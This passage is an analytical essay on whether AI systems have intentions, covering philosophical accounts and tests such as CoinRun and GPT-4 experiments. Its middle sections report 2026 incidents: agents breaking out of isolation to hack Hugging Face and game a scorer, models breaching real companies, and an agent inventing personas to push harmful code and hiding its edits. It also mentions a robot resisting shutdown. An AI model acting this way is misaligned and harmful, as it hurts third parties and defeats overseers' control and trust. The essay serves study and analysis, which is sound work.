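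Suppose that the sawmill is struggling and that the assistant puts a value of 5 on its survival. An order from the sawmill costs 4 and scores 10 − 4 + 5 = 11. A rival charges 3, but buying from it scores 10 − 3 = 7, because the sawmill closes without the order. If the sawmill were certain to survive, buying from the rival would score 10 − 3 + 5 = 12, so the assistant's reason for paying more was to keep the sawmill open. A manager could test this by telling the assistant that a rich customer had rescued the sawmill and seeing whether it switched to the rival.

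The formal condition compares the policy that the agent followed, $\pi$, with an alternative that it could have followed, $\hat{\pi}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum U\right] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\right]$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy (7 in the timber example). The right side is the utility it expects from the alternative policy if, in the situations *W*, the outcomes *Y* are fixed at the values they would have had under the actual policy (10 in the example). The agent intends those outcomes in those situations if the condition holds and no smaller set of outcomes or situations would satisfy it.

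The definition uses sets of outcomes because people often act for several reasons at once. In another of the paper's examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, and no single benefit would have persuaded her. If all three were guaranteed whether or not she gave, she would have no reason to give, so she intends all three. She also gets the charity's newsletter, but she doesn't intend to, because the set doesn't need to include it. The definition also limits intentions to particular situations, to exclude outcomes that happen by luck. A recommender that shows addictive videos intends its viewer to keep watching, but not on nights when she has fallen asleep with the app open, because any video would have kept playing and counted as watched.

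An agent also intends the steps it takes towards its goal. A robot that has to fetch coffee intentionally gets the beans, and if someone tries to switch it off on the way, it may intentionally resist because it could not fetch the coffee once switched off, even if it has no fear of death. But a man who burns down his garage for the insurance does not intend the side effect of destroying his neighbour's car, even if he knows that the fire will reach it. Lawyers have a wider notion, indirect intent, that covers side effects as certain as this one.

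Nobody can directly read off what a trained model values, so Ward and colleagues add a version of the test that uses only behaviour, in which an observer fixes the outcome and sees whether the policy changes. They prove that the two versions agree if the system would act optimally under every possible change and switches policy only for a strict gain. Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models meet these strong assumptions.

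The behavioural test has been applied to CoinRun, a video game in which a program is supposed to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later put the coin in front of the program, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end, so it had not been trying to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in varied places, did change course.

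The researchers also tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but not when the user mentioned an apple. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it steered the user towards "monkey" first and then moved on.

One test gave a result that is hard to believe. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken naively, this means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user and no longer had a reason to translate once the user already knew. The paper offers two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or the mention of C-4 may have led it to put more weight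 on avoiding harm, in which case the teaching may have been intentional. The manager would have the same problem with her story about the rescued sawmill, because a prompt that guarantees an outcome also contains new words, and the model may react to those.

The test is also looser in practice than in its definition. For GPT-4, the researchers counted any change in the meaning of its output as a change of policy. By that standard, a thermostat intends to keep a room warm, because it leaves the heater off if the room is certain to stay warm anyway. Strictly, its policy has not changed, since it follows one rule throughout. The banana results show that GPT-4 kept track of an outcome over several turns of conversation, but a system can do that without having a commitment in Bratman's sense.

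### Five systems compared

The table applies all six standards to systems that people might call agents. Dennett discussed thermostats and chess computers, Kenton and colleagues discussed the thermostat and the firm, and Ward and colleagues discussed GPT-4. The remaining entries extend the definitions to new cases, and some are debatable. The chess program is the traditional kind, which searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions.

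| System | Anscombe: "why?" applies | Davidson: reasons cause the action | Bratman: lasting commitment | Dennett: the stance predicts well | Adapts if its effects change | Loses its reason if the outcome is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | Barely | No, unless one includes its designers | Only if a changed output counts as a changed policy |
| Chess program | No | Only if a score counts as a desire | No, it recalculates every move | Yes | Only if someone updates its rules | Yes, for winning |
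| Chatbot | It gives answers, perhaps not its real reasons | Disputed | Weak, and only within a conversation | Often, but its goals vary with the prompt | Arguably, through the prompt | Yes, in some tests of GPT-4 |
| Tool-using agent | As for the chatbot | Disputed | Partly, if saved plans govern later steps | Usually, during a task | Arguably, if it learns of the change | Testable case by case |
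| Company | Yes, its officers can answer | Yes, if collective decisions count as reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A chess program comes close to meeting the formal test, because it has an explicit model of the game and an explicit score. Most people would still hesitate to say that it intends to win, which suggests that the test leaves out part of the ordinary idea of intention. The missing part may be commitment. The program could sacrifice its queen as part of an attack and drop the attack one move later, and it would not be abandoning a plan because it had never committed to one.

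The company does best, although it has no brain. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a well-organised group can hold views that do not simply repeat its members' views. Suppose the furniture firm's three directors are considering a new saw. Anna thinks the firm needs one and can afford it. Ben thinks the firm needs one but can't afford it, and Carla thinks it can afford one but doesn't need it. If the board votes on each question separately, the answer to both is yes by two to one, and the firm buys a saw that two of its directors think it should not buy. The firm will then plan around the saw, borrow for it and turn down conflicting projects, much as Bratman would expect.

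Companies therefore make it hard to argue that only something with a single mind can have an intention. But a company is made up of people who understand what they are voting on. Someone who thinks a group's intentions come from its members' minds can accept that the firm intends to buy a saw and still deny that its AI purchasing assistant intends anything. The assistant learned from text that people wrote, but those people were not deciding what the firm should buy.

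### Whether trained aims can be a system's own

An agent can have intentions without governing itself. An employee, for example, can intend to finish a spreadsheet that her boss assigned and she considers pointless. Operational autonomy is not enough for self-government either. A 2019 review cited by Popa found that most autonomous systems then available did not identify their own goals, though it predates today's language-model agents. Even when an artificial system does set goals for itself, Popa regards them as sub-goals. If the assistant decided to build up a reserve of oak before the winter, it would still be serving the goal of keeping the workshop supplied.

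In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed an influential view that whether a desire is fully a person's own depends on her attitude to it. An addict who hates his craving, for example, acts on a desire he would rather not have. For the assistant's aim of keeping timber in stock to be its own in this sense, the assistant would need to be able to consider that aim and keep or reject it for reasons. If it wrote "I endorse this goal", that would be little evidence that it had done so, because training can instil the endorsement as easily as the aim.

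People's aims come from outside too. The daughter of two doctors may want to be a doctor because of how they raised her, and nobody concludes that the ambition is really her parents'. So the fact that a system's aims came from training doesn't show that they aren't its own. But a child has friends, teachers and a body that her parents did not design, and most parents hope that she will one day be able to disagree with them. A developer chooses which behaviour to reward in a product, and can retrain the product if it starts to behave differently. Training is therefore closer to an upbringing in a strict sect, whose leaders also control how a child learns to judge the sect. These are still differences of degree, because a developer could train a system to question its aims and then accept the results. Whether the system governed itself would then depend on how it used that freedom.

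In CoinRun, the program aimed to reach the end of the level, although its designers wanted it to get the coin. Yet it could not examine that aim or give it up. A machine may therefore pursue something that no human chose and still have no self-government. Such a machine may still fit the agent picture, which requires only that no human's purpose fully explains what the system pursues.

### The case for machine intention

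The boldest defence comes from Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*. They argue that sophisticated language models like ChatGPT are full cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires and intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss a similar question more cautiously, and in the version they published in a journal in 2026, Goldstein and Levinstein describe Cappelen and Dever's argument as a direct one from what the models can do. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

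1. ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions.
2. Anything that really answers questions and makes suggestions has beliefs, desires and intentions.
3. So ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and intentions.

A sceptic can say that the first premise uses "answers" loosely, as when people say that a calculator answers a sum. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued roughly this in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), where he said that a simple question-answering program built on a language model does not, properly speaking, have beliefs, since the model only generates likely continuations of text. Cappelen and Dever call this kind of reasoning the "Just an X" fallacy. A description of the low-level mechanism does not rule out a higher-level one. If it did, describing how brains work would rule out beliefs in people too. They also reply that hallucinations and planning errors don't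 disqualify the models, because people also make things up and plan badly.

The second premise has support from philosophers who reason in the opposite direction. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) maintain that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them. They think that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions, and conclude that the output is meaningless. Both sides connect saying something with intending something, so which argument seems better depends on whether one is more confident that ChatGPT answers questions or that it has no intentions. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the wider dispute to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, and this looks like an example.

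A language model's text could have meaning without the model having intentions if the model is like a library, which passes on what human writers meant without meaning anything itself. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend this idea up to a point, and argue that even new sentences can inherit their meaning from human text. They think new reference is harder to explain this way. If a chatbot invents a name for a product that nobody has named before and keeps using it, no earlier writer used that name for that product. The chatbot's intention would explain how the name came to refer to the product, though perhaps the user's acceptance of the name would too.

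Goldstein and Levinstein say that beliefs and desires require both internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representations is strong. One of their main examples is a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

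The probe might have found information that the model never used. Researchers can check by editing the internal activity, for example so that a black square registers as white, and seeing whether the model's next move changes to suit the altered board. If it does, the representation helps cause the behaviour, which is part of what Davidson's account requires. The model is also unlikely to have relied on memorisation, because it did equally well on the quarter of possible games that the researchers left out of training, those that begin with one of the four opening moves.

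A model can represent a game board without wanting anything. Goldstein and Levinstein think that whether a chatbot has desires and intentions depends mainly on whether its outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but the data inconclusive. They also raise the possibility that language models differ so much from familiar minds that there is no fact about whether our present concepts apply to them.

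The Othello work counts against the claim that language models only shuffle words, but it supports the idea that they have beliefs much better than the idea that they have desires. Frankish (2024) observes in *What are large language models doing* that people converse for reasons. They ask a question because they want to know something and think the hearer may be able to tell them. Showing that a chatbot has an accurate picture of the world is not enough, because one would also need to find similar reasons behind its questions.

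### Having nothing at stake

Many people feel that a machine can't intend anything because it has nothing to gain or lose. This argument assumes that intending an outcome requires having a stake in it, and that a language model has no such stake. The second assumption is plausible for present systems. Rewards during training adjust the model's parameters, but a deployed assistant receives nothing when its task succeeds. Popa draws a related contrast between organisms, which have goals such as survival and reproduction, and artificial systems, whose purposes are given to them by a research programme.

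The first premise is doubtful. An executor who sells a stranger's house for the heirs intends to sell it, though she may not care about the price. The objector can answer that she must care about something, perhaps her fee or her duty. But neither Bratman's account of intention nor Dennett's includes that condition, and the objector would need an argument for adding it. Having a stake in the outcome seems more relevant to whether a system can be harmed than to whether it can plan.

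Intention is easy to confuse with consciousness, but a woman who takes her usual turning home while thinking about dinner intends to go home, and she need not feel herself intending it. Cappelen and Dever deliberately leave consciousness out of their case, and *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which examines arguments against attributing mental states to language models, describes their position as neutral on it. But Goldstein and Levinstein mention theories on which representing the world depends on conscious experience, and under those theories a system that feels nothing could not intend anything. They set these theories aside, mainly because it is difficult to say whether an AI system could have experiences. Under the causal and planning accounts, researchers can investigate a system's intentions without settling that question first.

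### Whose goals are they?

Popa's argument is less sweeping than her paper's title suggests. She gives the example of software that monitors a patient's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when it is unsure. Its workings alone don't explain why it errs in that direction. It does so because its designers wanted to encourage patients to seek help. From cases like this, she argues that the goals of AI systems come from people, and that an account of agency must include those people and their goals to assign responsibility properly. She is willing to grant AI systems "a sense of agency", but not moral agency.

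Her first premise is too strong if it means that people always choose the goal a system ends up pursuing. The CoinRun designers set up the training but did not choose the goal of running past the coin. Popa could reply that the designers' goals still explain why the program exists and why its behaviour counts as a mistake. That is a good reason to keep human goals in the analysis, but the program could also have a further goal that no person chose.

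An aim can be mine even if someone else gave it to me. A soldier who builds a bridge on a general's orders still intends to build it. Popa therefore makes a stronger case for holding designers responsible than against machine intention. The argument is consistent with a system having intentions and answering to people who are responsible for them.

### The role-play objection

In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Shanahan and two colleagues went on to describe chatbots as playing characters. A language model learns from the words of many people, real and fictional, and can continue a text as any of them might. An actor who plays a thief does not intend to steal. Similarly, if a chatbot writes that it wants to escape, we can conclude only that it is playing a character who wants to escape.

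In the guessing game Twenty Questions, a human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot may say that it has thought of one and answer each question consistently. But if the user regenerates the final reveal several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all of them compatible with its earlier answers. It had apparently never settled on an object, and on Bratman's account it had no intention to reveal any particular one. A model that wrote "teapot" in a private file before the first question and consulted the file before every answer would be different, because the file would have kept its choice fixed.

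The comparison with actors is imperfect because an actor playing a thief has intentions of his own, such as getting through the scene, while it is unclear who or what would be behind the chatbot's character. An actor who really takes a spectator's wallet has also stolen it, even if he stays in character, and when the purchasing assistant plays a diligent buyer, the firm's money really leaves its account. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention a view of AI content on which a system's surroundings help determine what its goals and intentions are about. On that view, the words "order 40 planks" might express an intention to buy timber when the model is connected to a real sawmill, but not when it is writing a short story.

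The objection is most persuasive when a single sentence can give the model a character or remove it. GPT-4 wanted the user to say "banana" because someone had typed that goal into its instructions, and different instructions would have given it a different goal. But developers also train their models further to keep one fairly steady character, and the steadier it is, the less the distinction between model and role explains. If the assistant kept favouring the struggling sawmill after the manager changed its instructions, its name and the tone of its prompt, there would be little point in saying that only its character wanted to.

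## Whether the AI incidents of 2026 show intention

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or companies during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations. Agents that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried to plant harmful code in public software. In every case, the testers had set the agents a hacking exercise and switched off safeguards that ordinary customers' versions have. These conditions explain why the agents hacked something, but not why they went after targets that nobody had assigned.

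Suppose that a furniture firm's purchasing assistant got into a sawmill's private price list. There are at least four possible explanations, and each predicts something different:

- The manager specified her purpose badly, perhaps by typing "get the lowest price, whatever it takes". A clearer instruction would have prevented the break-in.
- The assistant needed the prices to place its order, so the break-in was a step towards its assigned goal. It would have left the list alone if the timber had already been on its way.
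- The model was imitating its training text, which contains many stories about clever machines breaking into things. Changing the wording or the setting would matter more than changing what the prices were good for.
- The assistant had an aim of its own. It would go after such lists on unrelated jobs and under different instructions, even when that made its assigned job harder.

An AI system could intend a break-in without having any aim of its own, because a step towards an assigned goal may be intentional.

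### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions said that any other method would fail. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, meant to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

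In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models were not explicitly hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that many agents had written in their reasoning, the text a model produces before it acts, that the attack was outside their task. One wrote this reason for continuing anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The employee may still have been right, since knowingly going outside a task doesn't require an intent to break anything.

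According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions online. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had got the flag the wrong way. OpenAI had not included that check, so they could have passed by handing in the flags.

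The agents' false belief about the scorer is good evidence about their motive. They could already produce flags, so they had no need to attack to get them, but the attack made sense for a system that held this belief and was seeking a passing score. The goal and the belief together explain the attack, much as Davidson's account of acting for a reason requires. The coordinating agent with the largest role before the attack also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test targets. It seemed to lose interest when its helpers found no connection, though its record ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of time.

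OpenAI's figures support this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved, so agents that could pass honestly mostly stayed out of the discussion. Difficulty may not be the only cause. Hard tasks also keep agents working for longer, and the agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join in.

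But OpenAI had set the tasks to measure how well its models could hack, not to obtain passing scores, and a faked pass would have spoiled the measurement. In its own summary, OpenAI calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The instructions were clear, so if people specified a purpose badly, they did so mainly in training. OpenAI searched its training records and found that cheating had sometimes earned a reward. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software got hold of the original, copied it and scored well. Such behaviour became more common as training went on. The CoinRun program had picked up its unintended goal in a similar way.

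The agents' help for one another is harder to explain as a step towards an assigned goal. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results might be useful to others. One agent promised to run such an experiment, tried to put it off for two hours, and then decided to keep its promise under pressure from another agent. That looks rather like a commitment in Bratman's sense, although the investigators could not confirm that the agent ran the experiment. Many of these agents also thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment withdrew its own when it judged the risk to its task too high.

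OpenAI suggests that the models were generalising from training in which they had worked with other agents through an official tool. Imitation may explain some of the vocabulary, since words such as "collective" and "permadeath" could come from science fiction or a video game. It is a weaker explanation for why the agents kept changing their plans in response to failures.

The agents worked hard to fool the automatic scorer, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they reasoned about how to escape human notice. If the agents had been protecting some aim of their own from human interference, one would expect them to hide it from people. No agent alerted a person either, and at most six considered it. One refused to join the attack because it was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences, or something close to it, while apparently taking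 part in the wider hacking.

The investigators also had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, 66 in infrastructure and credentials generally, and 21 in helping peers. An interest in credentials doesn't necessarily show a desire for power, because an agent that only wanted to score well could also want them. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself taken part in the attack, and they noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading.

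### The breaches that Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, about one in 23,500, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Each model had to find a flag on a fictional company's network. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the exercise, the instructions wrongly stated that everything was simulated and that the model had no internet access.

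In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and took data from it. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. In the last, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic says it found no evidence that a model pursued a goal of its own, and regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure. This is mostly convincing. If the instructions had been true, nearly everything the models did would have been part of the exercise Anthropic had set. The models probably also learned from public accounts of hacking contests to follow up every lead, but imitating a good contestant would look much the same here as carrying out the task.

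Opus 4.7 wrote in all four runs that the system was real, but continued. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic says this reasoning explains every run in which a model recognised a real system and continued, but its own account of the incident supports that explanation for only two.

Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026, and never reconsidered. In a person, such a convenient conclusion would suggest a wish to carry on. But the instructions had already told the model that nothing was real, so it may have made an ordinary mistake. To find out, one could give it equally poor evidence that a target was real and see whether it stopped as readily as it had continued. Anthropic reports no such comparison,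 and cautions that the three incidents were not a controlled experiment.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access, so a false instruction saying they had none cannot explain their actions. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. These counts do not give reliable rates, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which left notes and accounts that later agents found and used.

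That agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI concludes that the agent did all this to complete its task, and that deception was a by-product. The testers had also specified the task badly. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including that nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But AISI says this does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents did similar things when they had everything they needed. The model could have learned confidence tricks from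 its training text, but it edited the posts in response to a particular obstacle, which fits pursuing a goal better than simple imitation.

AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, it did not intend to deceive a real person, just as Louis did not intend to hit the pedestrian.

Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the companies' products. That is hard to believe of AISI, which has no models to sell. And Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said its agents were involved.

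### The missing experiments

Each explanation could be tested by rerunning the same situation with one thing changed. The reports contain only some of the necessary evidence.

| Explanation | What would test it | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models | AISI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly specified purpose | Give clear limits and true information | Tested in part: a stricter set-up greatly reduced such behaviour | Not tested | Not tested |
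| Step towards the assigned goal | Guarantee a pass, or provide an honest way to get one | Agents with solvable tasks rarely joined; nobody guaranteed a pass | Not tested | Some agents went out of bounds even with a way to solve the task |
| Imitation of training text | Change the story but keep the same rewards | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Aim of the system's own | Look for the same pursuit across unrelated tasks, at a cost to each | Similar habits appeared in training, where they could earn rewards | The search turned up six runs, all within one kind of exercise | Not tested |

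The stricter set-up used the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's coding product. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this set-up could reduce attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of their former rate. This suggests that the tendency to attack such systems depended heavily on circumstances, which is some evidence against a fixed aim. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result does not show which mattered.

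Some of these experiments are no longer easy to do. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. The terms of their investigation also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. The Decoder reported that METR, for which they were working, had said in July that this and the underlying "motives" were among the main things such investigations should establish.

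### The warning from ape-language research

A year before these incidents, researchers at AISI warned against reading too much into this kind of evidence. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that people do not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe once signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan, and some observers thought she had invented a name for it. She may just have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that another chimpanzee, Nim, could form sentences, but his recordings showed that Nim was often copying or responding to what his teacher had just signed.

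Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming, including relying on striking anecdotes, lacking controls and clear hypotheses, and describing machines too readily in human terms. They do not rule out scheming, but they want better experiments.

The reports of 2026 are open to some of the same criticism. An agent that wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the others makes a better story than the thousands that never found the message board. Wijk and colleagues describe agents as excited and altruistic, but they had no comparison that could distinguish altruism from a trained habit of cooperating. The situation may also have prompted the behaviour, as Nim's teachers prompted his signs. The agents had been set to hack, and many had tasks they could not complete honestly.

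One good reply is that a single well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. AISI makes roughly this point about its own incident when it says that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new". We can also know that intruders were inside Hugging Face's servers without having to interpret a gesture, as people did with Washoe. The records are much fuller too. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

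More transcripts do not settle the question of motive, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its choice. The warning therefore applies much more to claims about the agents' motives than to claims about their actions.

### What is left of the amplifier picture

A defender of the amplifier picture can describe all three cases as human mistakes. OpenAI rewarded cheating without noticing and set impossible tasks, Anthropic gave its models false information, and AISI put too few limits on its agents. Leaving aside who is to blame, this account explains most of Anthropic's runs well, since the models in those runs did roughly what their instructions asked.

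This explanation works less well for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's mistakes can explain how its agents came to pursue a passing score by any means, but nobody intended them to. The attack therefore gives some support to the view that AI systems have intentions of their own, even if these agents never chose or endorsed the aim that training gave them.

The amplifier picture also implies that an outcome should disappear when the purpose behind it does. The attack did die down when a large share of the agents stopped running at once early on 12 July, for unknown reasons. But deleting messages had not stopped agents from communicating. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the service that an earlier group of agents had been using to communicate, which erased their message board, and by 8 July new agents had built another. OpenAI notes that the research model had trained while agents were already communicating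 this way.

Agents also passed work to one another. The agent that started the new board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more time, and the newcomer later directed hundreds of others. A project could therefore continue after the run that began it had ended. OpenAI could have ended this one by stopping every run, but it did not detect the suspicious activity that led it to Hugging Face until 19 July, six days after the attack was over.

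## Why people come to treat machines as agents

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had about 1,300 transcripts but still could not be sure what the agents wanted. Most people attribute desires to machines on far less evidence, and did so long before machines could hold a conversation.

### From moving triangles to a program that talked

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short silent film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a rectangle with a flap for a door. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, mostly people, and a typical story had a large triangle bullying a smaller one while the circle tried to get away. The shapes had no faces or voices, so the students could base their descriptions only on the movements.

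The students who described a triangle as a bully may not have meant it literally. A story about a bully is also the quickest way to report a complicated series of movements, and they may have been speaking like a forecaster who says that a storm is trying to reach the coast. Heider and Simmel did not ask whether anyone thought a triangle could be angry.

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that looked for a keyword in whatever the user typed and rearranged the sentence according to a template. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, who can repeat a patient's statement back without knowing anything about the world. If a user typed "My boyfriend made me come here", ELIZA swapped the pronouns and replied "Your boyfriend made you come here". Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet she asked him to leave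 the room while she used it. He later called such reactions "powerful delusional thinking" (quoted in Peters, 2026, *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*). Her request doesn't quite show delusion, since people also hide their diaries without thinking that a diary is listening.

Psychologists use the term anthropomorphism for attributing human-like qualities to other things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a research review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), compares chatbots with clouds in which people see faces. Until recently only people produced long, relevant and original replies, so such replies suggest a mind behind them. Freire and colleagues add that this impression may persist even when people know they are typing to a computer.

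An experiment on politeness separated behaviour from belief more clearly than ELIZA did. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford, describe it in *The Media Equation* (1996). Participants took a lesson from a computer and then rated how well it had taught them. Those who gave their ratings on the same computer rated it more highly than those who used a different computer or paper, much as people soften their opinion of a teacher who asks for it in person. Afterwards they denied having been polite to a machine. Reeves and Nass concluded that people respond socially to computers automatically, without believing that computers have feelings to hurt. The effect may not last, however. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment with desktop computers for a paper published in 2023 and did not find the effect, perhaps because people had got used to them.

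### Why some machines seem to have minds

Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three causes of anthropomorphism in 2007:

- People know human minds better than anything else, so they use them as a model for whatever looks or acts somewhat human.
- They want to predict and control what happens around them, and guessing at a thing's intentions is one way to do so.
- They want company, and will look for it in objects and animals if they lack it elsewhere.

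Later experiments supported the second and third causes. In one, by a team led by Waytz, people given descriptions of gadgets were more inclined to say that a gadget had a mind of its own if its description made it sound unpredictable. In another, Epley's team used film clips to put people in different moods. Compared with people who had watched other clips, those who had watched a man stranded alone on an island then described their pets as more thoughtful and considerate.

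All three causes apply to a chatbot, which uses human language, can answer the same question differently on different days, and offers company even at two in the morning. An AI purchasing assistant at a furniture firm offers little company, but a clerk who cannot work out why it dropped a supplier may well say that it dislikes that supplier.

People attribute different kinds of mind to different beings. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 completed online surveys in which people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each survey, people saw two characters at a time and judged which was more capable of something, such as feeling pain or planning. Their answers about 18 capacities varied mostly along two dimensions. "Experience" covered hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and "agency" covered self-control,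 memory, planning and communication. People rated the baby high on experience and low on agency, and God the other way round. They rated the robot as having some agency but almost no experience.

The two dimensions were associated with different moral judgments. People thought characters with more agency were more deserving of punishment if they did harm, and were more reluctant to hurt characters with more experience. Other researchers have found one dimension or three, depending on the characters and questions, so the two dimensions are more a useful summary of people's answers than a fixed account of how they see minds. The difference in moral judgments suggests that someone could treat an AI system as a capable planner without feeling any need to be kind to it.

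### Autonomy, sentience and a fictional assistant

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tested how describing an AI as autonomous or sentient affects people's reactions to it. After three pilot studies with 374 people, they ran four experiments in which 2,702 American adults read about a fictional AI office assistant called Corion. Some participants read that Corion could turn itself on, acted independently, and had "decided" to stop doing calculations and read about wind instead. Others read that it could do none of this. The researchers also varied Corion's sentience, or capacity to sense and feel, so that it enjoyed a cool breeze in some versions and felt nothing in others. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, and answered questions about Corion and AI in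 general.

| Experiment | Participants | What the descriptions varied | Perceived threat from AI | Moral concern for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | Rose | Rose on both measures |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | Rose | Rose clearly on one of two measures |
| 3 | 741 | Autonomy and sentience | Rose with autonomy only | Rose more with sentience |
| 4 | 1,451 | The same, without the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" | Rose with autonomy only | Rose with both, slightly more with sentience |

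Autonomy raised perceived threat in every experiment that varied it. Sentience raised it only in the second experiment, where participants who read that Corion had feelings also rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale, although the text had not mentioned autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that this inferred autonomy, rather than sentience itself, worried participants. The effect of autonomy on perceived threat was small, at about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and roughly 0.3% of the variation in answers in the last.

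The paper gives sentience a larger role than autonomy in raising moral concern. The third experiment supports this well, and the fourth only slightly. In the first two, which used separate groups of people, autonomy had, if anything, the larger effect. It seems safer to say that both ideas raise moral concern and that sentience probably raises it more. Neither had a consistent effect on support for banning advanced AI.

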